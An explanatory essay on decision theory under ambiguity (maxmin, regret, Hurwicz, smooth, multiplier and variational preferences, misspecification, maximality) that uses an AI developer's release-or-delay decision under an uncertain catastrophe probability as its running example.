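Under the maxmin rule, the developer delays because 0 is higher than −2.40 and −40.50. The comparison does not include the 7.79 units it might have gained.

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed, is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule, the developer releases with safeguards, which would do 2.40 units worse than delaying if *p* is really 5%. Delaying risks a larger regret, because it would do 8.99 units worse than releasing at once if *p* is really 0.1%. A missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) develops a version in which some distributions in the set count for more than others.

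The answer depends on the benchmark. Suppose the developer compares each option with the best result it could have achieved had it known whether the catastrophe would happen, which is +10 without a catastrophe and 0 with one. The largest expected regrets are then 50 for releasing now, 11.9 for safeguards and 9.99 for delay, so the developer delays. Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose we return to the first benchmark and add a bet that loses 5 if the system is not dangerous and gains 235 if it is. At a *p* of 5%, the bet has an expected value of 7 units, which raises the largest regret for safeguards to 9.40 and leaves delay's at 8.99. The bet's largest regret is 13.75, so the developer turns it down, but adding the bet has still made it switch from safeguards to delay. The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out this kind of reversal to Savage, who eventually agreed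 that it was a flaw.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a third rule in 1951. A person picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and values each option at

α × (its lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected value).

With α = 1 this is the maxmin rule, and with α = 0 the decision-maker considers only the best case. (Some authors attach α to the best case instead.) Releasing now is worth 8.99 − 49.49α to the developer, and releasing with safeguards is worth about 7.79 − 10.19α. The developer therefore releases now if α is below about 0.03, delays if α is above about 0.76, and uses safeguards in between.

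A precise Bayesian reaches these same thresholds by dividing her weight between 0.1% and 5%. No option here does better as *p* rises, so every option has its worst case at 5% and its best case at 0.1%. A Hurwicz chooser with α = 0.6 therefore makes the same choices as a Bayesian who puts 60% of her weight on the higher figure, and a maxmin chooser makes the same choices as someone certain that *p* is 5%. An observer who saw only this decision could not tell caution about ambiguity from pessimism about AI. The two can lead to different choices in problems like Ellsberg's, where the options have their worst cases under different distributions.

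Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs his argument for this feature. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the probabilities of three states compares an option that pays 10, 0 and 0 with one that pays 0, 10 and 10. Each option pays the same amount in the last two states, so she can merge them and compare 10 and 0 with 0 and 10. If she has no reason to care which state brings which payoff, these are equally good. For the same reason, she must value 0, 0 and 10 as highly as 10, 0 and 0. She must therefore value it as highly as 0, 10 and 10, so raising the middle payoff from 0 to 10 makes no difference to her.

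This conflicts with the natural thought that an option becomes better if it improves in one state and gets no worse in any other. According to the essay, the focus on the two extremes is too restrictive. A person with a credal set does know something about the states and need not accept every step of the argument. But if she uses Hurwicz's rule, she still ignores that safeguards are the best option for most values of *p* between 0.1% and 5%.

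### Where the range ends

A maxmin developer's choice depends only on the upper end of its range, and the developer delays if that end is above 3.85%. The other two rules also depend on the upper end, but less. If the lower end is fixed at 0.1%, a developer that uses Hurwicz's rule with equal weights delays once the upper end passes about 7.6%, and one that minimises regret against the first benchmark delays once it passes about 8.2%.

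The upper end of a range is often the hardest part to defend. Carlsmith's high-end figure of about 40% was for all AI development up to 2070, rather than one release. But a developer whose upper end was anywhere near 40% would delay under the maxmin rule, however good the evidence for lower values.

Including every probability that the evidence allows avoids an arbitrary endpoint, but it can make the maxmin rule seem far too cautious, as Hill describes. If a person knows nothing about an urn of black and white balls, the evidence allows any proportion, so the lowest chance of drawing black is 0. Under the maxmin rule, she would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold 1 black ball and 99 white ones.

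One reply is that a credal set represents what a person believes, and her beliefs can go beyond the evidence. A precise Bayesian's beliefs do too, since she gives the unknown urn a single probability. If the chooser's set runs only from 40% to 60%, she prefers the unknown urn to the one with a single black ball and still prefers a known 50% to either. But she then needs a reason for stopping at 40%. She might think that lopsided urns are unlikely, or she might just be willing to put up with some ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem cannot separate these explanations, because it recovers the set from her choices. Hill cites a related result that if two maxmin choosers have the same utilities, the one who is more averse to ambiguity has a set that contains the other's. The width of a chooser's set therefore reflects her attitude to ambiguity as well as her beliefs.

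This matters whenever one group supplies the facts and another supplies the values, such as when climate scientists advise a government. Suppose an AI developer tells a regulator that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. If the developer chose that range partly to suit its own tolerance for ambiguity, a regulator who applies the maxmin rule to that range unknowingly adopts the same tolerance. The regulator would need to ask separately which probabilities the evidence excludes and how cautious to be about the rest.

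### Missed gains and dangers on both sides

A maxmin chooser still responds to gains, but it can ignore those whose own probability is ambiguous. If safeguarded release were worth 11 units without a catastrophe instead of 8, its lower expectation would be 0.45 and the developer would choose it over delay. Now suppose instead that safeguarded release might also lead to a medical breakthrough worth 1,000 units, with a probability known only to lie between 0 and 50%. The worst distribution gives the breakthrough no chance, so the lower expectation of safeguarded release is still −2.40 and the developer still delays. On the most favourable distribution, delaying gives up about 500 units in expectation.

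Delay ranks first in the original example because it carries no danger of its own. The result changes if a less careful competitor might release something similar in the meantime. Suppose that release has probability *q* and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Delay's lower expectation is then −1,000 times the highest value of *q* that the developer cannot exclude. If that value is above 0.24%, the developer prefers releasing with safeguards. If *q* could be as high as 5%, delay has a lower expectation of −50 and becomes the worst of the three options.

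A person who uses the maxmin rule must therefore look for the worst case of every option, including inaction. If she searches hard for the dangers of release but assumes that waiting is safe, the rule will favour waiting because she examined only one option's dangers. When release and waiting both carry an ambiguous chance of catastrophe, her choice can depend on a small difference between two upper bounds that she has little evidence for. The rule then no longer gives her a simple reason to hold back, though this does not show that she should use a different rule, since a precise Bayesian would also have to estimate *q*.

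### When maximin suits regulation

Writers on regulation usually discuss *maximin*, a simpler and harsher rule under which one ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release decision the worst outcomes are −1000, −200 and 0, so a regulator following maximin would always require delay. The maxmin rule leads to the same choice if the credal set includes every value of *p* from 0 to 100%, but not if the evidence narrows the range. Sunstein objects that maximin could force regulators to eliminate a danger even if they knew its probability was between 0.02% and 0.05%. A maxmin developer with that range would release now, because the lower expectation of release is about 9.5.

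The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice. He thought it reasonable only in special circumstances, where the chooser cannot assign probabilities with any confidence, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would risk outcomes she could hardly accept if she chose differently. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Taking the first would be foolhardy with no idea of the probabilities. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which is itself a rough judgement about probability. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster argued similarly about nuclear power.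 Sunstein notes that the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date, and takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to specific problems.

One of several objections to maximin that Sunstein considers is that the argument for it is trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify removing a possible catastrophe when that means giving up almost nothing. Sunstein accepts much of this, because precautions in real disputes usually mean giving up a lot. He writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A regulator who cares about those gains does not meet Rawls's second condition and needs some other reason to follow maximin.

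Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that this example supplies the probabilities the chooser is supposed to lack. His reply works for pure ambiguity but, as he acknowledges, less well when the regulator has a range of probabilities.

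Other critics follow Savage and deny that anyone lacks probabilities. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that Bayesians have any basis for an answer. He and precise Bayesians disagree about whether a probability inferred from someone's behaviour gives her a good enough reason to act. The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure ambiguity is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range. He concedes this but thinks we are living with some of the exceptions.

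Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit test for using maximin. The regulator asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what she would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, compared with a ban. Maximin would have her ban it, but if a loss of $10 million matters little, she has good reason to allow it. Maximin is easiest to justify when one option has a far worse downside and the possible gains are similar. She should also consider how many such dangers there are. A society that spent heavily to eliminate one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for other serious hazards, including some with a 90% chance of occurring.

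Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it." This is in some tension with his earlier point about the gains from AI, since his test supports maximin most when precaution means giving up little. The test fits measures that reduce the worst harms while giving up modest benefits better than it fits a ban on the technology. In the release decision, safeguards reduce the payoff by 2 units if there is no catastrophe and prevent 800 units of loss if there is one. Delay prevents another 200 but reduces the payoff by another 8, assuming that waiting is safe.

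### Dividing resources among causes

Someone who dislikes ambiguity may also have a reason to divide her resources, much as she had a reason to toss a coin over the unknown urn. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity that receives it is effective, and 1 unit if it is not. A donor who maximises expected value gives everything to the charity that is more likely to be effective. If the two are equally likely to be effective, she is indifferent between dividing the money and giving it all to one.

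Suppose each charity's chance of being effective could be anything from 25% to 75%. Giving all $200 to one of them has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5. The value of dividing the money depends on how the two chances are related. If they always add up to 100%, as they might for two research programmes based on rival theories of a disease's cause, giving $100 to each has an expected value of 3 under every distribution. A maxmin donor prefers this, as does anyone who uses Hurwicz's rule with more than half the weight on the worst case. The maxmin donor may prefer it even if one charity is slightly better on its own. But if both chances could be 25% at once, the lowest expected value of dividing the money is also 2.5, so she gains nothing from it.

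Buchak contrasts this with aversion to risk. A donor who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can have reason to divide her money even when she knows every probability, as long as the two charities do not always succeed or fail together. For the ambiguity-averse donor, the case for dividing her money depends on whether a low probability for one charity goes with a high probability for the other. If many donors already support the first charity, though, she might reduce the overall ambiguity most by giving everything to the second. Whether she should count their donations depends on whether she is trying to do the most good with her own money or to help donors as a group do the most good with theirs.

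The same reasoning can count against efforts to prevent catastrophe. Buchak compares a programme that reliably adds about 1 unit of good with "existential insurance", which lowers the chance of a disaster that would destroy 100 units by one percentage point. Both add 1 unit of expected value. But suppose a donor knows only that the insurance lowers the chance by somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Its expected benefit is between 0.5 and 1.5 units, and if she is averse to ambiguity she prefers the reliable programme. Aversion to risk favours the insurance, because it makes the disaster less likely, so a donor with both attitudes could choose either.

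Ambiguity aversion can favor or oppose a precaution, depending on what the decision-maker is unsure about. In the original release decision, the developer knows that delay prevents the catastrophe but not how likely the catastrophe would be without it, so delay removes the ambiguity. If the developer knew that catastrophe was likely but not whether delay would help prevent it, its aversion to ambiguity would count against delaying.

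## Weighing rival probability models with added caution

A developer using the maxmin rule gives every probability from 0.1% to 5% the same standing and ignores everything above 5%. But people who state a range usually find some values in it more credible than others, and would not be very surprised if the truth lay slightly outside it. Several other rules allow for this. Some weight rival probability models, others measure how far each model lies from a best guess, and all allow aversion to ambiguity to range from slight to extreme.

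### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed evaluating an option in three steps. The chooser works out its expected utility under each probability model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed results, using second-order probabilities as weights:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × φ(EUᵢ(*f*)),

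where *w*ᵢ is the weight on model *i* and EUᵢ(*f*) is the option's expected utility under that model. If φ is a straight line, this reduces to simple averaging over models. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, a bad result under one model lowers the average by more than an equally large good result under another model raises it. The person then dislikes options whose expected utility depends heavily on which model is right, much as a risk-averse person dislikes options whose payoff depends heavily on luck.

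A concave φ produces Ellsberg's choices. Suppose someone thinks the urn is equally likely to hold no blue balls or 60. The bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning in both cases, while the bet on blue has a chance of 0 or 2/3. The average chances are equal, but a concave φ favors the bet whose chance doesn't vary, so she prefers red. For the same reason, she prefers "blue or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance in both cases, to "red or yellow", which has a chance of 1 or 1/3.

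A convenient choice of φ is −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues show that a person with this function has a constant attitude to ambiguity, meaning that adding the same utility to every outcome of every option never changes her ranking. We can express the result in ordinary units as the sure payoff she would value equally, which is −(1/*a*) ln Σ *w*ᵢ exp(−*a* EUᵢ).

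Suppose the developer gives equal weight to 0.1% and 5%. Releasing with safeguards has an expected utility of 7.79 under the first model and −2.40 under the second. With *a* = 0.1, the two exponentials are 0.459 and 1.271, their average is 0.865, and −10 × ln 0.865 is 1.45.

| Ambiguity aversion (*a*) | Release now | Release with safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15.76 | 2.70 | 0 |
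| 0.1 | −33.64 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −39.11 | −1.03 | 0 |
| Limit as *a* grows | −40.50 | −2.40 | 0 |

The developer releases with safeguards if *a* is below about 0.26 and delays if it is above. The last row gives the maxmin values, the limiting case.

Unlike a maxmin chooser, this developer responds to changes in the weights and to the size of the stakes. If it put only 10% of its weight on the 5% probability, safeguards would be worth 2.10 at *a* = 0.5, and it would not switch to delay until *a* reached about 0.96. If it kept its original weights but every payoff were ten times as large, safeguards would be worth −17.07 at *a* = 0.1, and it would delay.

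The model also separates beliefs from attitudes more cleanly than the maxmin rule does. The weights represent what the developer believes, and φ represents how much the developer minds not knowing which model is right. In principle, a developer could report its weights to a regulator and let the regulator choose *a*.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from preferences over two kinds of bets: bets with known odds and bets on which probability model is right. A person has a concave φ if she is more risk averse about bets on the models than about bets with known odds. For example, a manager might think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed, but be more cautious about betting on that than about entering a lottery with a 20% chance of winning.

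Bets on models may be impossible to settle. After a single release, nobody could tell from the outcome whether *p* had been 0.1% or 5%. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the bets can be on any checkable event that would lead the person to adopt one of the probabilities, such as finding out which expert is best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derive the formula from preferences over ordinary options. They give special attention to people who believe that data could eventually identify the true probabilities, a belief that is hard to hold about an event that can happen only once.

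### An opponent who distorts the odds

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from a different worry. A central bank may have one good model of the economy and know that it is only an approximation. In 2001 they borrowed a technique from control theory, in which engineers design systems to work even if their equations are slightly wrong. The decision-maker imagines an opponent who sees which option she has chosen and then changes the probabilities to make it turn out badly. The opponent pays a price for moving away from her reference model, so large distortions are worthwhile only if they do a lot of damage. These *multiplier preferences* value an option at

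*V*(*f*) = min over *p* of [EU*ₚ*(*f*) + θ × *R*(*p*‖*p*₀)],

where *p*₀ is the reference distribution, *R* is the distance between the two distributions and θ is the price per unit of distance. A high θ expresses trust in the reference model, and with an infinite θ the person simply maximises expected utility.

The distance is *relative entropy*, the sum over all states of *p*(*s*) × ln(*p*(*s*)/*p*₀(*s*)). It is zero if the distributions are identical and small if it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. It is infinite if the opponent assigns positive probability to an event that has zero probability in the reference model. If a developer's reference model assigns zero probability to catastrophe, this rule therefore gives no protection against it, however low the developer sets θ.

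Suppose the developer's reference probability is 0.707%, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 5%. The opponent's best move is to multiply the odds of catastrophe by exp(*g*/θ), where *g* is the gap between an option's two payoffs (208 for safeguards and 1,010 for releasing now). The table lists the distorted probability and resulting value for each option.

| θ | Safeguards: distorted *p* | Safeguards: value | Release now: distorted *p* | Release now: value |
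|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.71% | 6.53 | 0.71% | 2.86 |
| 500 | 1.07% | 6.18 | 5.1% | −12.60 |
| 50 | 31% | −10.44 | over 99.99% | −752.4 |

Delay is always worth 0, and the developer switches to it when θ falls below about 73. At θ = 50, the developer values safeguards below −2.40, their value under the maxmin rule, because the opponent can now push *p* far beyond 5%. The same θ also affects different options very differently. At θ = 50, the developer evaluates immediate release as if catastrophe were practically certain.

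In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2008) points out an equivalent formula, −θ ln Σ *p*₀(*s*) exp(−*u*(*f*(*s*))/θ). It ranks options exactly as expected utility would for someone who fully trusted the reference model but was more averse to risk. An observer of the release decision therefore could not tell whether the developer doubts its 0.707% figure or is sure of it but strongly averse to large losses.

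An observer can tell them apart by also offering bets with known odds. The multiplier chooser applies her extra caution only where the odds are unknown, so she prefers to bet on Ellsberg's known urn. Strzalecki points out that the difference between what she would pay for the two bets can be used to calculate θ. If a risk-neutral chooser values a $100 bet at $50 on the known urn and $45 on the unknown one, her θ is about 248 when one dollar equals one unit of utility.

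### Penalties of other shapes

Relative entropy is only one way to charge the opponent. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow a general penalty *c*(*p*), so that an option is worth

*V*(*f*) = min over *p* of [EU*ₚ*(*f*) + *c*(*p*)].

These *variational preferences* become multiplier preferences when the penalty is θ × *R*(*p*‖*p*₀), and they become the maxmin rule when the penalty is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it. The maxmin rule's penalty is unusually abrupt, since if the set's upper limit is 5%, the opponent can choose 5% without penalty but cannot choose 5.1% at all.

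A chooser can also combine a limit on the probabilities considered with a penalty. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) does this for statisticians who trust only some of their model's implications. Its "constrained multiplier" criterion excludes some distributions and penalizes the rest by relative entropy. Suppose the developer keeps θ = 50 but is sure that *p* is no higher than 5%. For release with safeguards, the opponent then chooses 5%, which gives an expected value of −2.40 and a penalty of 2.79. The total is 0.39, so the developer releases with safeguards. It would delay under the maxmin rule with the same limit, and also under the multiplier rule with no limit.

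The penalty makes the worst case milder here because it is added back to the option's value. A distribution far from the reference model has to be very damaging before it determines the choice. But the penalty has this softening effect only when both rules cover the same distributions. Removing the 5% limit makes the worst case much harsher, as the multiplier table shows.

The smooth model with an exponential φ fits the same pattern. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, show that it is equivalent to an opponent who changes the weights on the models and incurs a penalty of 1/*a* per unit of relative entropy. In the earlier example with *a* = 0.1, the opponent raises the weight on the 5% model from 50% to 73%. This lowers the expected value of safeguards to 0.30, and adding the penalty of 1.15 raises it to 1.45. Because this opponent cannot introduce a new model,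 safeguards can never be worth less than −2.40.

### When every model may be wrong

An opponent who changes the weights on models represents a different doubt from one who changes the probabilities inside a model. Hansen has built much of his later work on this difference, dividing uncertainty into risk in the usual sense, ambiguity and misspecification. *Ambiguity* is not knowing how much weight to give each of several probability models. *Misspecification* means that none of the models is true, so all of them may give flawed probabilities in ways the chooser cannot specify.

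Ambiguity has a narrower meaning here than in Ellsberg's work, where it covers any doubt about probabilities. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes it from fear of misspecification by what a person expects from further evidence. Someone facing ambiguity expects that enough relevant information would lead her to settle on one of her models, while someone who fears misspecification does not commit to expecting this.

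In the release decision, the developer faces risk because a catastrophe might happen even if *p* is 0.1%. It faces ambiguity because it does not know whether to believe the model that gives 0.1% or the one that gives 5%. It faces misspecification if both models share a false assumption, such as that the system will behave after release as it did in testing. Changing the weights on the models would not correct that error. Misspecification differs from unawareness because the developer has listed catastrophe as an outcome and may only have its probability wrong.

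Hansen and Sargent interpret the existing axioms for variational and multiplier preferences as expressing doubt about the weights rather than the fear of misspecification that prompted their own work. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) offers axioms for a rule that includes both. The decision-maker has a set of "structured" models that she can defend on scientific grounds, such as the rival climate models available to a policy maker. The "unstructured" models around them have no such support and serve only to test how badly the structured ones might mislead her. In the simplest version of the rule, the opponent picks the least favourable structured model and then distorts it, subject to a penalty based on relative entropy.

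If the developer treats every *p* from 0.1% to 5% as a structured model and sets the penalty weight on departures from these models at 500, the opponent moves from 5% to about 7.4%. Safeguards are then worth −4.73, compared with −2.40 under the maxmin rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a protective belt. In their framework, a maxmin chooser knows that her models may be wrong but makes no allowance for it. Certainty independence, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler used in place of full independence, would force her to make no allowance, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues weaken it.

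Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that someone who allows for too many ways of being wrong may find that she can say little of value about her decision. The effects of added caution are also harder to predict when several people interact. Formenti studies players who repeatedly play a game and see only part of what the others do. Better feedback reduces the number of stable patterns of play, but making the players more averse to uncertainty has no consistent effect on those patterns.

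### Choosing the amount of caution

All of these rules require at least one number that the evidence about catastrophe does not supply. To use the smooth model, the developer must choose both the weights, as a precise Bayesian would, and *a*. With equal weights, raising *a* from 0.25 to 0.27 changes the developer's decision from releasing the system to delaying it.

Strzalecki's comparison of urns could measure θ in a laboratory, using bets of $100. But applying that θ to the release decision would require a utility scale that covers both dollars and catastrophes. It would also require stable attitudes to ambiguity, which many of the people Voorhoeve and colleagues tested did not have.

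Economists who use multiplier preferences often set θ by asking which distortions they could detect with the available data. Suppose ten comparable releases had caused no catastrophe. The chance of that record would be 93% if the reference probability of 0.71% were right, but only about 2% at the 31% that the opponent chooses when θ is 50. The developer could conclude that θ = 50 is too pessimistic for evaluating safeguards. This method works well for an economy with decades of monthly statistics. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no comparable releases, in which case the developer could rule out hardly any distortions.

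Andrews and colleagues accept that researchers may not know how averse to misspecification they are, and look for estimators that do nearly as well as possible across different degrees of aversion. In the simple settings they study, they find easy rules that come close to the best available. The developer has no option that comes close to the best across different degrees of aversion. Delay gives up 6.53 units if the developer fully trusts its reference model, and safeguards are 10.44 units worse than delay if θ is 50.

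### A taste or a requirement of reason

Klibanoff and colleagues treat aversion to ambiguity as a taste, like a dislike of risk. Although they grant that the case for violating the sure-thing principle is debatable, they think it beyond dispute that many people who are unsure of the probabilities would, on reflection, find the violation justified. If aversion to ambiguity is a taste, nobody needs to justify a particular *a*. But a developer's taste is a weak basis for a decision that endangers other people, and a regulator would have no reason to defer to it.

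Formenti makes the stronger claim that Ellsberg's choices are rationally defensible, at least when the stakes are high enough. He cites an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that, without past frequencies or real symmetries, it may be more rational to admit that the evidence does not single out one probability than to pick one for the sake of consistency. This is a good reason to reject a single probability, but it does not establish how cautious to be afterwards, so a person could accept it and still set *a* close to zero. Hansen and Sargent suggest replacing "rational" with "prudent", since there are several incompatible sets of axioms for rationality.

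Hill reports an objection specific to the smooth model. Ellsberg's choices seem justified because the evidence about one urn is weaker, and the strength of evidence should affect beliefs. Yet the model represents beliefs with ordinary probabilities and uses φ, which represents a taste, to make weak evidence matter. The model's defenders can reply that evidence does affect the weights, because good evidence concentrates them on similar models, so φ has little effect.

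The reply is incomplete, because the same weights can have different origins. If the developer knew that a fair coin toss had fixed *p* at either 0.1% or 5%, its overall probability of 2.55% would be an ordinary known risk, and Klibanoff and colleagues would not apply φ to it. They would apply φ if the developer had chosen equal weights because it had no idea which figure was right. The developer must therefore judge separately how good its grounds for the weights are.

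Hill describes an alternative that represents this judgement separately. A person holds a series of credal sets, one inside another, and is more confident that the truth lies in the larger ones. The higher the stakes, the larger the set she uses. A developer might be fairly confident that *p* is between 0.5% and 2%, but highly confident only that it is between 0.1% and 5%. If the developer used the narrower set, the lower expectation of safeguards would be 3.84 and it would release the system with safeguards. If the stakes were high enough to require the wider set, it would delay. The sets represent beliefs and the link between stakes and confidence represents caution, but the developer still has to decide how much confidence to require when a catastrophe is possible.

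### Rival models in climate economics

Climate policy is the most developed real case of choosing among rival probability models. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) shows twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. All come from reputable research groups, but they differ considerably, mostly because the groups use different climate models.

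Heal and Millner advise against naively averaging the twenty models, because the models share data and physical equations and so are not independent estimates. A good average would have to account for this overlap and for how well each model predicts. Forecasters can do that with election polls because they can check each pollster's accuracy against past results.

The record is much less helpful for the models that economists use to link climate to growth. The world has warmed only a little since the industrial revolution, so the effect on growth is hard to detect. Modellers also enter some crucial quantities by hand, such as future population or the path of world output without climate damage. Even a model that reproduced the last century well might fail in the next, because theories of growth and technical change have a patchy record of prediction. Economic theory has no record comparable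 to that of the physics behind climate models, which has succeeded in many other applications. A developer estimating *p* is in a position more like the economist's than the physicist's.

Heal and Millner conclude that merging rival distributions into one mixes objective information with largely arbitrary judgements, and they recommend considering decision rules that use several. Their argument also counts against the smooth model, because its weights would be just as arbitrary as those in an average. A variational rule needs no weights on the models, but the policy maker then has to choose a penalty.

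Climate models also illustrate misspecification. By convention, economists often assume that damage depends on the square of the temperature rise. Heal and Millner say this assumption has no empirical or theoretical justification, although it strongly affects estimates of what extreme warming would cost. If every model in a set uses this formula, averaging the models or choosing the worst one won't protect a policy maker from an error in the formula, so she would have to consider distributions outside the set.

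Some disagreements in climate economics are about ethics rather than probabilities. Heal and Millner quote the economist Robert Pindyck on two estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus's work implied about $20 or less and Nicholas Stern's more than $200, largely because they valued the welfare of future generations differently. Treating the two figures as rival probability models and penalising the spread between them would misrepresent an ethical dispute as a lack of evidence.

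Hansen and Sargent object to the common assumption that uncertainty favours doing nothing until more is known, since waiting can do more harm than acting early. If a policy maker is unsure how much damage warming will do but confident that cutting emissions reduces it, the imagined opponent makes high emissions look worse, which gives her reason to cut them sooner.

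## Leaving some options unranked

All the rules described so far rank every pair of options. To get such a ranking, the developer had to add something its evidence did not supply, such as a single probability, a set of weights or a penalty for distorting the odds. The developer could instead rank two options only where the evidence supports a ranking. Otherwise, it would hold that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

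### Indeterminate belief

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term *indeterminate belief* for the state of someone who knows her own mind perfectly well and finds no exact degree of belief there. His main reason for taking it seriously was conflict. Members of a committee can disagree, and Levi argued that a set of distributions represents their disagreement better than a compromise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how a compromise can go wrong. Suppose two experts both think that two safety failures are independent. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3, so they put the chance of both failures at 1/9 and 4/9. The average of those figures is 5/18. But the average probability of each failure is 1/2, and if the failures were independent the chance of both would be 1/4. The averaged opinion treats the failures as connected,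 although both experts deny it. Levi thought that one person could be torn in the same way between different bodies of evidence. (The example sits awkwardly with his own theory. He required credal sets to be convex, and a convex set that contains both experts' opinions also contains their average.)

The philosopher James Joyce based his case on the difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. A person might give heads a probability of 1/2 for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and also for an untossed coin of unknown bias. But her evidence has far more weight in the first case. Joyce would represent the first belief by 1/2 alone and the second by the whole range from 0 to 1.

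A precise Bayesian can correctly reply that the two beliefs differ in resilience, but this gives her no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin. Her reply will therefore satisfy only people who think that preference is a mistake. Joyce's proposal also has a problem, because the width of a range does not always reflect the weight of evidence. For example, a second witness who contradicts the first adds evidence but may justify a wider range.

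Indeterminate belief also allows a person with a credal set to turn down both sides of a bet. Someone with a single probability must find at least one side acceptable, because if one side has an expected value of *e*, the other has −*e*.

### Maximality, E-admissibility and the status quo

*Maximality* permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a third rule, under which a decision-maker keeps to the status quo unless an alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution.

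If *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 5%, maximality and E-admissibility both permit all three options in the release decision, since each is the best one for some value of *p*. Under Bewley's rule, the choice depends on what the developer is already doing. If it has not released the system, it delays, because neither kind of release is better than delay throughout the range. If the system is already on the market without safeguards, the developer leaves it there, because adding safeguards or withdrawing the system would lower expected value if *p* is 0.1%. Bewley's rule therefore favors the status quo, even when changing it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

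To see how the other two rules differ, suppose the developer could also run a limited trial that gains 3 units if there is no catastrophe and loses 100 if there is one. Its expected value is 3 − 103*p*. The trial is better than delay if *p* is below about 2.9%, better than releasing with safeguards if *p* is above about 4.8%, and better than releasing now if *p* is above about 0.8%. No single option beats it throughout the range, so maximality permits it. But E-admissibility forbids it because it is never the best option. Safeguards beat it whenever *p* is below 3.85%, and delay beats it whenever *p* is higher.

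In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) criticizes maximality because it can permit an option that no distribution recommends. He finds E-admissibility no better, partly because it can permit an option in every pairwise comparison but forbid it in a larger choice. For example, E-admissibility would permit the trial if the developer compared it with each of the other three options separately, but forbids it when all four are available. The two rules agree about the trial if the developer is willing to choose between safeguards and delay by tossing a fair coin. The coin toss has an expected value of 4 − 104*p*, which is higher than the trial's for every *p*, so maximality also forbids the trial.

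Mogensen also argues that maximality can accommodate Ellsberg's choices, whereas E-admissibility cannot, because no single distribution supports both. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because E-admissibility permits each choice taken separately. Betting on red is best if the urn has fewer than 30 blue balls, and betting on "blue or yellow" is best if it has more. Unlike the maxmin rule, neither rule gives a person a reason to prefer the known odds.

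The two rules also use different parts of the range. *A note against the maximality rule* objects that maximality considers only the extremes, which is true in the release decision. The gap between two options changes linearly with *p*, so an option that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between. If the developer thought *p* could only be 0.1% or 5%, maximality would still permit the same three options, but E-admissibility would forbid releasing with safeguards, which is best only for values in the middle.

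### Evidence that would settle the release decision

Narrowing the range can remove options. The table shows which options remain for each of four ranges, and the choice under Bewley's rule if the developer has not yet released the system.

| Range for *p* | Permitted by maximality | Bewley's rule, starting from delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | Release now, safeguards, delay | Delay |
| 0.1% to 3% | Release now, safeguards | Safeguards |
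| 0.3% to 5% | Safeguards, delay | Delay |
| 0.3% to 3% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

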